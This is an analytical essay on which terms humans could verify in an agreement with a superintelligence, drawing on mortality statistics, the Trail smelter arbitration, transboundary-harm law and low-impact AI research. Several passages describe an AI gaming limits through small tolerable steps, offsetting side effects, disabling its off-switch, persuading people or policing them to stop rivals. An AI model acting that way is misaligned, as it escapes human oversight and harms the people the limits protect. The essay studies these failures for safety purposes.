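Even a badly drafted headcount rules out extinction. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because the third also prevents everything later generations might have done. People who agree with him should value a floor of even a few million very highly. The limits on death rates cover most of what the floor misses, since no AI could kill a billion people over a decade without exceeding them.

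Health figures also tend to worsen before a society visibly breaks down. Amartya Sen (1998) argued in *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* that death rates reflect food, clinics, schooling and public order, much of which income figures leave out. Recorded infant mortality in the Soviet Union began to rise in the early 1970s, partly because registration improved, and in 1976 the French scholar Emmanuel Todd used the rise to predict the end of the Soviet system. When the Russian economy collapsed in the 1990s, male life expectancy fell from about 64 to under 58 in four years.

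Cuba is a good test, because its doctors had strong reasons to keep the official infant mortality rate low. They couldn't do this once the economy failed, and the rate rose from about 4 per 1,000 live births in 2018 to above 7 in 2021, where it remained in 2024. An AI that wanted to keep such a rate level while people's food, water and medicine ran short would have to restore some of them.

Sen's evidence shows that life expectancy in England and Wales rose by more than six years in each of the decades containing a world war, compared with between one and four years in the other decades of the period. He credits the sharing of food and medical care. Civilian survival improved even though people lived under rationing, conscription and censorship. Good survival figures are therefore strong evidence that people are being fed and treated, but weak evidence about whether anyone is ordering them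 around.

It also matters who keeps the series. Between 1958 and 1960 world life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years, mainly because of the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward. China's official death rate rose from 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960, but the government released those figures only around 1980. Until then, outsiders could argue about whether a major famine had taken place. By the formula above, a random sample of about 430 people would have had an 80% chance of revealing a rise that large within a year. Because the famine was far worse in some provinces than in others, a real survey would have needed several thousand people in many villages. It would also have needed permission from the government whose policies were causing the famine.

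## What would a territorial guarantee keep out?

Negotiators who cared about self-rule as well as survival might ask for land. If an AI promised to keep itself and its machines out of a mapped area, the people inside could run their own affairs. The promise also looks easy to check, since humans would only have to watch for intruders.

### Why a coastline makes a good limit

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) why limits on fighting so often follow rivers and coasts. Two enemies who want to avoid total war each have to guess where the other will stop, and they do best with a focal point, an answer that stands out to both. For example, people who will win a prize if they all pick the same number above 0 without talking tend to pick 1. A shoreline stands out on a map in the same way. "Except at the water's edge, all movement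 is a matter of degree", Schelling wrote. An army that holds half an island can pass off another mile's advance as a small change, but it can't do that with a sea crossing.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, shows with a simple game why this matters. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Let $q$ be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back then pays if

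$$0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above one half. Each side holds back only if it thinks the other will probably do so too, and a conspicuous line gives both a reason to think that.

Goldstein argues that a war between humans and AIs would lack most of these lines. AIs have no territory of their own, so humans can't offer to spare an AI's land if it spares theirs. Data centres are often inside human cities, which makes it hard to attack the AI without killing people. Armies usually get weaker further from home, which helps keep the peace between distant countries, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AIs.

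The last point seems right about software, which can be copied to a machine near its target, but less right about drones and factories. A superintelligence might also acquire territory. If it ran mines and solar farms, it would own many valuable things in particular places, and humans could draw a boundary around them.

A superintelligence would also know which lines humans notice, but humans couldn't respond in kind if it crossed one, and Schelling thought that limits hold better when each side can do this. Goldstein's argument covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger ones because fighting humans would be about as easy for them as stepping on an anthill is for a person. So a clear border would help humans recognise a breach by a superintelligence, but it wouldn't solve the commitment problem, which is that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise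 to keep today's terms.

### Antarctica for the AIs

Goldstein proposes creating the missing symmetry by giving AIs a physical state, for example in Antarctica. A war could then be fought over that state's borders instead of spreading everywhere. He also suggests a list, based on an idea the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955, that would match each human city with a computing centre the AIs would lose if they destroyed that city.

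Antarctica has some advantages as a site for an AI state, since hundreds of kilometres of sea separate it from the nearest continent and almost nobody lives there. A promise to stay out of Australia would leave the AI free to use the oceans, the Moon and everywhere else the agreement doesn't mention, whereas a promise to stay inside Antarctica would make an AI factory anywhere else a breach. Humans would then have far more area to watch, but they wouldn't have to know what a factory was for to identify a breach.

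An AI that could get the rest of the solar system would have little reason to accept such a small share, though. The threat to its computing centres also works only if it has no copies elsewhere. And Goldstein himself warns that sides find it hard to bargain over things that make their owner stronger, as high ground does in a war. Land on which an AI can build power stations and computers is that kind of thing. (There is also a legal obstacle, since the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and suspends the territorial claims of seven states.)

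The AI state could flood the world's coastal cities without leaving Antarctica. Melting enough land ice to raise the sea by one metre takes about $1.2\times10^{23}$ joules. If the AI state used 20 terawatts, about as much power as all of humanity uses now, and all the heat went into the ice, the sea would rise by a metre in about 190 years. Most of the heat would escape into the air and then into space, so the melting would take longer, but the AI state might use a hundred times as much power.

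### Six ways into a territory

A border on a map divides only the surface. To live safely inside it, people would also need some control over the ground below, the air and orbits above, the water that flows in and the radio signals that pass through.

| Part of the human sphere | How humans could detect entry | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Satellite images, patrols, visits to random points | Small or disguised machines |
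| Subsurface | Seismometers that pick up digging, gravity surveys that reveal cavities | Slow digging at great depth |
| Air | Radar, cameras and microphones | Machines the size of insects |
| Orbit | Radar and telescopes, which can follow objects wider than about 10 cm in low orbits | What a satellite is doing |
| Water inflow | Flow gauges and chemical samples at the border, test wells for groundwater | Substances nobody tests for |
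| Radio spectrum | Receivers that locate transmitters | Equipment that only listens |

Underground intrusion is hard to detect even when the opponent is human. South Korea has found four tunnels that North Korea dug under their heavily guarded border, the last in 1990. A defector's information helped it find one of the earlier three. South Korea may not have found them all.

States control the air above their land, but no treaty fixes the height at which that control ends (many people use 100 kilometres). A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and passes over many countries. The AI couldn't promise to keep its satellites out of the space above Australia unless it gave up most low orbits. Negotiators would have to ask the AI to stay out of whole bands of orbit, or settle for limits on what its satellites may do, which are much harder to check than where the satellites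 are.

Radio is a different problem because people inside the border might want the signals. An AI that kept every machine out could still talk to everyone with a receiver, so a term about entry would have to specify whether a very persuasive broadcast counts. The six parts also depend on one another. For example, humans could hardly watch the surface from orbit if the AI controlled the orbits.

### Smoke from Trail

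Much of the law on cross-border damage without trespass goes back to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. The United Nations reprinted the two awards in UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952). Trail lies in a narrow valley of the Columbia River, about seven miles north of the United States border. In 1925 and 1927 the smelting company built two chimneys 409 feet high and increased its output. By 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day as sulphur dioxide. The gas drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

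A farmer, J. H. Stroh, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it had done damage and paid several farmers. The payments stopped in 1928, when their neighbours formed an association whose members couldn't settle without its consent. A joint commission later valued the damage through 1931 at $350,000. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay this, and the two governments set up a tribunal, with an American and a Canadian member and a Belgian chairman, to decide what damage had been done since 1931.

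The tribunal had to decide whether there was an injury, whether the smelter had caused it, and how much the damage was worth. Nobody disputed that the trees were in poor condition. American experts mostly blamed the smelter's gas, while Canadian experts mostly blamed insects, disease, drought, logging and fire. The tribunal thought the experts were all honest but that each side had probably overstated its case.

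The tribunal learned more from the automatic recorders that both governments had installed along the valley, which had measured sulphur dioxide for much of each year since 1931. Both sides' witnesses believed that surface winds carried the gas. But the recorders often detected it at almost the same moment at places many miles apart, and a slow wind along the ground would have reached those places at different times. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled down the valley in a stream high above the ground. On summer mornings the Sun warmed the ground, the air mixed, and the gas came down everywhere at once.

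The tribunal valued the crop damage by comparing yields inside and outside the affected area and using the gas records to estimate what farmers would have harvested in clean air. Damage to the forests was harder to value because neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932, when the period in dispute began. The tribunal had to rely on a Canadian forester's survey from 1927–28, and it complained that the missing baseline had made its task unnecessarily difficult.

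The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000. It refused to pay shopkeepers who had lost trade because their customers were poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". It also awarded nothing for the slag that the smelter was dumping into the river, because the United States had produced no evidence that the slag caused damage. The dumping continued until 1995, and in 2012 the smelter's owner admitted in an American court that some of the slag had ended up in Washington.

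The tribunal ordered almost three years of experiments with balloons, aircraft and new instruments before it set permanent rules. Its final award, in 1941, barred the smelter from causing further fume damage in Washington and limited its emissions. The hourly limits in *Trail Smelter Arbitration* depended on the season, the time of day, the wind and how well the air was mixing. They ranged from 11 tons of sulphur in the best conditions to none when the air was still before and just after sunrise and the wind was unfavourable. The smelter also had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop if the air was still, whenever a recorder six miles away showed 0.3 parts per million or more for 40 minutes in the growing season and the wind was unfavourable.

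A few weeks later the tribunal's scientific advisers noticed that, read literally, the limits would often shut the whole smelter, because a little gas always escapes from the furnaces. They had meant to limit only the roasting plants, and the tribunal wrote to both governments to explain this. A superintelligence might not accept such a correction so easily if the mistake favoured it.

By the tribunal's account, the temporary rules worked, since it found no new damage after the first award (*Judicial Decisions Involving Questions of International Law*, 1941). But the two countries were neighbours of similar standing, and the tribunal remarked that an American company might one day damage Canada in the same way, so each had an interest in a fair rule. Humans would have trouble persuading a superintelligence that it might someday need the same protection from them.

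### How much harm is "significant"?

The tribunal knew of no earlier international case about air pollution, so it relied on disputes between American states, such as Georgia's complaint about copper smelters in Tennessee. It concluded that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only if the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing.

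Sixty years later the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, wrote a broader version in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001). Harm there includes damage to people, property or the environment, and the two states don't need to share a border.

The articles apply only where there is a risk of "significant" harm. The Commission's commentary sets this threshold above detectable harm but below serious or substantial harm. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry, farming or the environment, and that effect must be measurable by objective standards. The Commission accepted that neighbouring states constantly affect each other in small ways, and treated harm below the threshold as tolerable. It also counted a small chance of disastrous harm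 as a significant risk, so the articles could cover a dangerous reactor near a border before it caused any harm.

A threshold of this kind creates two problems in an agreement with an AI. Somebody has to decide what counts as "significant" in each case, and a superintelligence could argue about that word for years. The AI could also proceed in small steps, each tolerable on its own.

The duty in the articles is also weaker than the one in the Trail award. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm, and if it has done so, it may have met its obligation even if harm follows. This is a promise about conduct, and if an AI made it, humans would have to judge compliance by looking at how the AI makes its decisions. The Trail smelter had to cause no damage, a result that farmers and recorders could check.

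States haven't turned the articles into binding rules. The UN General Assembly took note of them rather than adopting them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and no treaty had come out of them by July 2015 (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The underlying duty not to harm other states is binding as customary law, but even states that accept it have been slow to commit to a written version.

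### Heating the planet from the other side of the border

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the heat hardly affects the global climate. The heat from a much larger industry would affect it, even if the industry stayed entirely within its own territory.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet, day and night. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of that, so the Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts per square metre. Over its surface of $5.1\times10^{14}$ square metres, that is about 120,000 terawatts.

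Suppose that the AI's machines release heat equal to 1% of this, or 1,200 terawatts. That is 60 times what humans use now. Winds and ocean currents spread much of the effect around the planet, and the average extra heating is

$$\frac{1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{W}}{5.1\times10^{14}\ \text{m}^2}\approx 2.4\ \text{W/m}^2$$

The Earth warms until it radiates the extra 2.4 watts per square metre to space. The radiation from a simple warm body rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating 1% more requires a temperature about a quarter of a percent higher. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 K, so it would warm by about 0.6 K.

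The real planet warms more because of feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. With feedbacks, each degree of warming sends only about 1.2 extra watts per square metre out to space, so the warming is

$$\Delta T\approx\frac{2.4}{1.2}=2\ \text{K}$$

The feedbacks are uncertain, and a reasonable range is about 1.5 to 2.5 K. The oceans would delay the full effect for a long time. The same calculation gives these results for other amounts of heat:

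| Heat released (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Extra heating (W/m²) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (human energy use today) | 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.03 K |
| 120 | 0.1% | 0.24 | 0.2 K |
| 1,200 | 1% | 2.4 | 2 K |
| 6,000 | 5% | 12 | 10 K, if the formula still held |

An industry that started at today's 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every two years would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 12 years.

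The warming from energy use depends on the source of the energy. Fusion and fission add heat that the Earth wouldn't otherwise have received, as do power stations in orbit that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on a bright desert absorb more than the sand would. To limit the warming, humans would therefore have to limit added heat, and a limit on energy use would be only a rough substitute.

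Humans could measure two degrees of warming with ordinary thermometers, but showing who had caused it would be harder. Humans are already warming the planet by burning fossil fuels, and an AI could blame them just as the Canadian experts blamed insects and drought. Physical evidence would help, as it did at Trail, because carbon dioxide warms the lower air and cools the stratosphere, whereas heat from machines on the ground shouldn't cool the stratosphere. Once temperatures had settled, the Earth would also give off about 1% more energy than it absorbed from the Sun. Satellites can track changes in that balance better than its absolute size, so humans would need their own measurements from before the machines started.

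A significance threshold could permit serious harm if it is applied to each site separately. If 50 AI sites each released 24 terawatts, any one of them would eventually warm the planet by about 0.04 K. That is smaller than the ordinary variation between years, so the site's owner could call it insignificant, but together the sites would release 1,200 terawatts. A limit should apply to the combined effect of everything the AI does.

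### Measuring effects at the border

Negotiators could write a term that limits changes to conditions in human territory, whether or not the AI has entered it. People would choose several hundred sites on and inside the border and run instruments there. The AI would promise to keep temperature, air composition, river flow and purity, radiation, and noise within the range recorded over, say, the 30 years before the signing.

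The United States proposed something like this at Trail. It wanted a fixed payment whenever the recorders showed too much gas for too long, with no need to prove that a crop had failed. The tribunal refused because the rule would hamper the smelter more than necessary. The American proposal looks better against a superintelligence, because a reading on a recorder leaves much less to argue about than the cause of a dead tree, and humans would probably lose most of the arguments. However, some alarms would be false. If nature alone pushed each reading out of its range once in a hundred years, 1,000 readings would set off about ten alarms in a typical year, so the term should take effect only when there are considerably more than ten.

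The agreement could also hold the AI responsible for any change, whoever caused it, so that humans would not have to prove the cause. But an AI that had to keep the temperature steady would have a reason to control what people burn, which would defeat the purpose of a territory where they run their own affairs. A safer term would subtract the effects of human emissions, which people can estimate for themselves, and hold the AI responsible for the remaining change.

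Instruments at the border can also raise the alarm too late. In winter, gas from the Trail smelter took two to eight hours to drift to Northport, and a recorder near the smelter gave some warning. In summer the gas arrived with almost no warning, and the only protection was to cut emissions before sunrise. Slow effects like warming are worse, since most of the cause is in place before the instruments show much. Humans would also want limits at the source, and inspectors would have to cross the border to check them. The Trail award gave investigators from both countries the right to visit the smelter and the farms.

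Instruments would not detect some losses. The AI could buy or use up things outside the border that people depend on, as the shopkeepers near Trail depended on their customers. It could watch people from orbit or persuade them by radio. It could also withhold something that would otherwise arrive, such as sunlight, and the term would cover that only if it were listed. Whether these actions count as interference depends on what people mean by being left alone.

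A guarantee of a listed quantity can also fail the recipient, even when the full quantity is delivered. In 1944 the United States promised Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River (about 1.85 cubic kilometres), an amount that gauges near the border could confirm. The treaty set no limit on salt. In 1961 an irrigation district in Arizona began pumping salty drainage water into the river system. Mexico still received the promised volume, but the water became so salty that farmers there blamed it for ruining their crops. The two governments did not agree on a salt limit until 1973, and Mexico got it because the stronger country upstream was willing to reopen the terms.

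## Can "leave us alone" be written as a physical rule?

The 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico promised Mexico water but did not mention its salt content. A promise of non-interference seems to avoid this kind of omission, because nobody has to list what people need. Humans wouldn't have to agree on how large the population should be or what makes a life go well. People who disagree about almost everything else could still agree to ask the AI to keep out of their affairs.

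Interfering with something means making it turn out differently than it otherwise would have. A "leave us alone" rule therefore needs a baseline, which the negotiators would have to choose.

### One river, three baselines

Suppose an AI has run a dam on a river for thirty years (the figures are invented). Before that, melting snow raised the flow to 1,000 cubic metres a second every spring and flooded the valley. The AI keeps the peak down to 400. People have since built a town in the valley that floods if the flow goes above 600. If the AI stopped working the gates tomorrow, the reservoir would overfill, the dam would burst, and 5,000 cubic metres a second would hit the town.

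Now the AI promises not to interfere with the river:

| Baseline | Peak flow that counts as no interference | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The river on the day of signing | 400 | The AI must hold the river at 400, whatever anyone else does |
| The river if the AI had never acted | 1,000 | The AI must bring back the floods |
| The river if the AI does nothing from now on | 5,000 | The AI may let the dam burst |

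The first baseline protects the town and is the easiest to check, since anyone can compare a gauge with an old record. But, like a promise of steady temperatures, it would give the AI a reason to control what people do, such as how much water farmers take upstream.

The second baseline sounds fair because it gives people the river they would have had if the AI had not acted. Following it would also flood a town that exists only because the AI did act. And people can't measure how the river would have behaved without the AI. They would have to model it, and the best model would probably be the AI's.

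Under the third baseline, the AI could stop operating the gates and claim to have left people alone. The longer it has run something, the more damage it can do by stopping, so this baseline protects people less as they depend more on the AI.

### The AI that was never switched on

AI researchers ran into the same choice while trying to design systems that do a job without wrecking everything around it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

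$$U = u - \mu I$$

where $u$ is success at its task, $I$ is its impact on the world and $\mu$ sets how much impact counts against success. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the "on" signal down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future if the signal got through ($X$) with the future if it didn't ($\neg X$).

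Physically, everything anyone does or doesn't do changes the whole future a little, so the AI needs to know which differences matter. One of their suggestions is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices in Shanghai. If $V$ is one possible list of values, then

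$$I = \max_V \left|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some quantity on the list. They concede that an AI which already controlled the world could set those quantities to any values it liked, so the method has to catch it earlier. Any agreement that consisted of a long list of measurements would have the same weakness.

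They also suspected there might be no safe setting for $\mu$. The mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Several low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together.

### Sushi and vases

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested the baselines in tiny simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human. Most of the agents penalized for any departure from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, because nobody could restore that state once the human had eaten the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

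In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under that baseline the agent can lose points at every step while the vase stays whole. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. This failure is called offsetting, and it looks much worse with people in place of the vase. If an AI under this baseline cured an epidemic, the world would differ from the one without the AI for as long as the survivors lived, and killing them would reduce the difference.

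The researchers' remedy, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an AI driver would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, the AI at the dam could, without penalty, damage anything that a burst dam would have destroyed.

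The researchers also had to decide how to measure a departure from the baseline. Write $\text{reach}(x,y)$ for how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it never can. If $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline and there are $N$ possible states $z$, then relative reachability gives the penalty

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\big(\text{reach}(s',z) - \text{reach}(s,z),\ 0\big)$$

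This measure is the average loss of options. A cruder measure gave the same maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that had broken one vase faced no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability does better, but it can barely penalize further damage once a lot has been done. If the only thing that can vary is which vases are whole, and we ignore the time it takes to break them, breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking an eleventh adds almost nothing. This happens because the formula counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but it would again require a theory of human good, which non-interference was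 supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the AI could still achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Besides its main reward $R$, the AI gets a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$, which can be random. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the AI could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty is

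$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

and the AI maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

$\text{Scale}(s)$ is the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how cautious the AI should be.

For example, suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, cleaning and making widgets. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second. A shortcut through a machine would change these to 12 and 2. The penalty is the total change, 2 + 4 = 6, divided by the do-nothing total of 16, which gives 0.375. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, this reduces the shortcut's reward from 1 to about 0.75. The robot would do better to take a slower route that earns 0.9 and changes nothing.

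The penalty also applies when the robot gets better at cleaning. Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability because an AI that avoids being shut down keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it disable its off-switch.

With 30 random auxiliary goals, their full version avoided the bad behaviour in all five small test worlds. Each altered version failed in at least one. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was already moving toward a human. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, it put the vase back on the belt.

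The AI's ability to delay an action also causes trouble. Suppose staying switched on forever is worth 250 to the AI. Disabling the off-switch now is worth the full 250, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the AI could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only the difference, 1, even though the choice decides whether humans can ever turn the AI off. The full version avoids this by comparing what happens if the AI does nothing for several steps after each choice, which requires a good model of the future.

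The formula has two further problems as a term in an agreement. It tracks only what the AI itself could achieve, so the AI could take things from people if having them made no difference to its auxiliary goals, or build a separate machine to gain the new abilities. The penalty is also calculated inside the AI, so even if a developer built it in, outsiders couldn't check that a superintelligence was still using it.

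Later work has kept the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for an agent that imagines the effects of its actions before acting, and penalises only harmful changes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, who would judge an AI's results against those expected if it handed every decision to a human.

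That last baseline, what would happen if human engineers ran the gates, is probably the best one for the river because it requires neither the old floods nor a burst dam. People could estimate it by keeping some similar dams under human control and comparing the results, much as the Trail tribunal compared crops inside and outside the smoke. This works only while there are still competent engineers and rivers that the AI hasn't affected.

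### Counting bits

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, recast the problem in terms of boundaries, the edges that separate a living system from its surroundings, such as cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. On this view, an AI has done too much when it violates a boundary, for example by encroaching on someone's privacy. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Other people can observe a preference only indirectly, through behaviour, but he thinks different observers can often detect a boundary by counting bits of information.

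To see how the counting works, divide the world at time $t$ into a person's interior $V_t$, their actions $A_t$, their perceptions $P_t$ and the environment $E_t$. The influence that gets in without passing through perception is

$$\text{Mut}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

This mutual information measures how much knowing the state of the outside world would improve your prediction of what the person will think and do next, if you already knew their current thoughts, actions and perceptions.

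Suppose an AI tosses a coin and uses a brain implant to make someone choose tea on heads and coffee on tails. The toss determines the choice, so the measured crossing is one bit. If the AI instead talks the person into choosing tea, the measure is zero, because the words enter through the ears and are already part of $P_t$. But Critch considers tampering with people's perceptions a violation, so he would need something besides this measure to catch a very persuasive AI.

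Nobody could calculate the quantity exactly, because that would take a complete description of a brain and its surroundings. But humans could check for crude physical boundary crossings, such as an implant, a drug in the blood or a machine inside the fence. These checks would be the easiest part of this research to write into an agreement.

### Asteroids and epidemics

Whether a "leave us alone" rule would forbid the AI to stop an asteroid depends on the baseline for measuring interference. If the AI must keep the Earth as it was when the agreement was signed, it has to deflect the asteroid, but it also has to prevent many changes that people want. If the baseline is a world without the AI, or one in which it does nothing from now on, deflecting the asteroid counts as an enormous interference.

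Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser. They suggest using two AIs. Each works out one of the laser's two coordinates and cares about its impact only in worlds where the other AI is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits. But this fails if each AI can tell that the other is running, which would be hard to hide from a superintelligence.

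Negotiators could add an exception for rescues to a "leave us alone" rule. An asteroid is an easy case, since astronomers can agree on its path and might have years of warning. An epidemic is much harder, because stopping it could mean mailing vaccines or sealing off a continent, and the AI might have only days to decide. A general permission to prevent deaths could even let the AI decide what everyone eats, since bad diets kill more people than most epidemics do.

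A narrower exception would name the threats, such as asteroids above a certain size and diseases above a certain death rate, and let the AI act only when humans ask. Some people would then die of threats the negotiators left off the list.

### A second superintelligence

The AI would also have a reason to interfere. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious rival to the first even if humans themselves might pose little threat. He thinks taking humans apart would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, especially if they were trying to evade the monitoring.

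Several commenters disputed the claim that the AI would have to kill everyone. Paul Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to keep humans' chance of seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion. Another commenter added that several superintelligent AI police per person would use little energy compared with a human body. These are guesses, but they seem plausible for an AI with the resources of a solar system. They are a decent reply to the claim, but they don't show that the AI would leave humans alone, because several AI police per person would be extreme interference.

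An AI would therefore be unlikely to promise non-interference unless humans promised not to build a rival and let it check. If building a superintelligence takes huge data centres, inspectors could at first visit only those and stay out of people's homes. But if the computing power and electricity needed halved every year, a project that needs 100 megawatts today would need about 100 kilowatts in ten years and 100 watts in twenty, roughly what a powerful laptop draws. Inspectors would then have to look inside every home. Nobody knows whether the requirements could fall that far.

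Humans could do the inspections and show the AI the results. That would keep its machines out of people's houses, but the AI would have to trust human inspectors to report on other humans.

### Would consent repair the rule?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross if the person consents. Critch gives the example of an electrician, who may enter your home to do the repairs you agreed to. The electrician would violate your boundary by hacking your thermostat to send emails from your account, even though this involves only electrical equipment. On this view, the AI could deflect an asteroid or inspect a data centre without violating any boundaries, as long as people had agreed.

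In chapter 4, Nozick asks whether someone may cross a boundary without consent and pay compensation afterwards. One of his objections is that the person who crosses would keep all the gain. Suppose a farmer would sell a field for as little as 10 and it is worth 50 to the AI. If the AI has to ask, they might settle on 30. If it can take the field and pay just enough to leave the farmer no worse off, the farmer gets 10. Nozick's other main objection is that allowing such crossings makes people afraid. If anyone may break your arm as long as they compensate you, you will worry even if nobody ever does it, and no attacker will owe you anything for the worry.

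Compensation also requires a baseline. For Nozick, full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the other party hadn't acted. If the AI's act was abandoning the gates, it owes the townspeople for everything they lost. If its act was taking over the river thirty years ago, the town would not have existed without it, and the AI might owe them nothing.

Building a rival AI is risky, since it might harm nobody or might destroy the first AI. Nozick couldn't find a principled point at which a risk becomes small enough to allow. He argued that people may sometimes ban a risky activity but must then compensate those the ban disadvantages. If others forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, they should help pay the extra expense of getting around. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that banned humans from building another would owe them compensation for what they gave up, such as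 the medicines a second one might have invented. Humans could write that compensation into the agreement and check that they received it.

An observer could confirm that people had said yes, but couldn't rule out that the AI had talked them into it. An asteroid also threatens everyone at once, so if each person's consent were necessary, one refusal among eight billion would block the rescue. Some people would therefore have to decide for the rest through votes or vetoes, which raise problems of their own.

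The AI at the dam could also offer to keep working the gates in return for whatever it wanted. In an earlier essay, *Coercion* (1969), Nozick distinguished threats from offers partly by asking what people could normally expect to happen. After thirty years the townspeople expect the gates to work, so the AI's proposal looks like a threat. The agreement could weaken the threat by requiring the AI to train human operators and let them run the dam alone for one full spring while it stands by.

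## How would humans measure their share of energy and matter?

A town that relies on an AI's dam would have less to fear if it had the energy and materials to build its own. Negotiators could therefore ask for a resource share, defined either as a fixed amount, such as a number of watts, or as a fraction of a total, such as 1% of all the energy the AI uses. A fraction is harder to check because humans also have to know the total.

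The obvious amount to ask for is the sunlight that reaches the Earth now. The Sun gives off $L = 3.83\times10^{26}$ watts in all directions. At the Earth's distance, $d = 1.496\times10^{11}$ metres, that light has spread over a sphere of area $4\pi d^2$. The Earth has a radius $R$ of $6.37\times10^6$ metres and blocks a disc of area $\pi R^2$, so its share is

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

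Earth intercepts about $1.74\times10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, roughly 8,700 times the power humanity uses. A superintelligence might refuse to leave people even that much. If it agreed, people could use light meters above the atmosphere to check that the sunlight was still arriving. The meters should read about 1,361 watts per square metre when facing the Sun.

### An amount or a fraction?

Suppose the AI uses 20 terawatts when the agreement begins, as humanity does now, and doubles its use every two years. The table compares a fixed grant of today's sunlight with a grant of 1% of the AI's energy:

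| Years after signing | AI's energy use (watts) | Fixed grant compared with the AI's use | 1% of the AI's use (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0\times10^{13}$ | 8,700 times as large | $2.0\times10^{11}$ |
| 26 | $1.6\times10^{17}$ | About the same | $1.6\times10^{15}$ |
| 50 | $6.7\times10^{20}$ | 0.03% | $6.7\times10^{18}$ |
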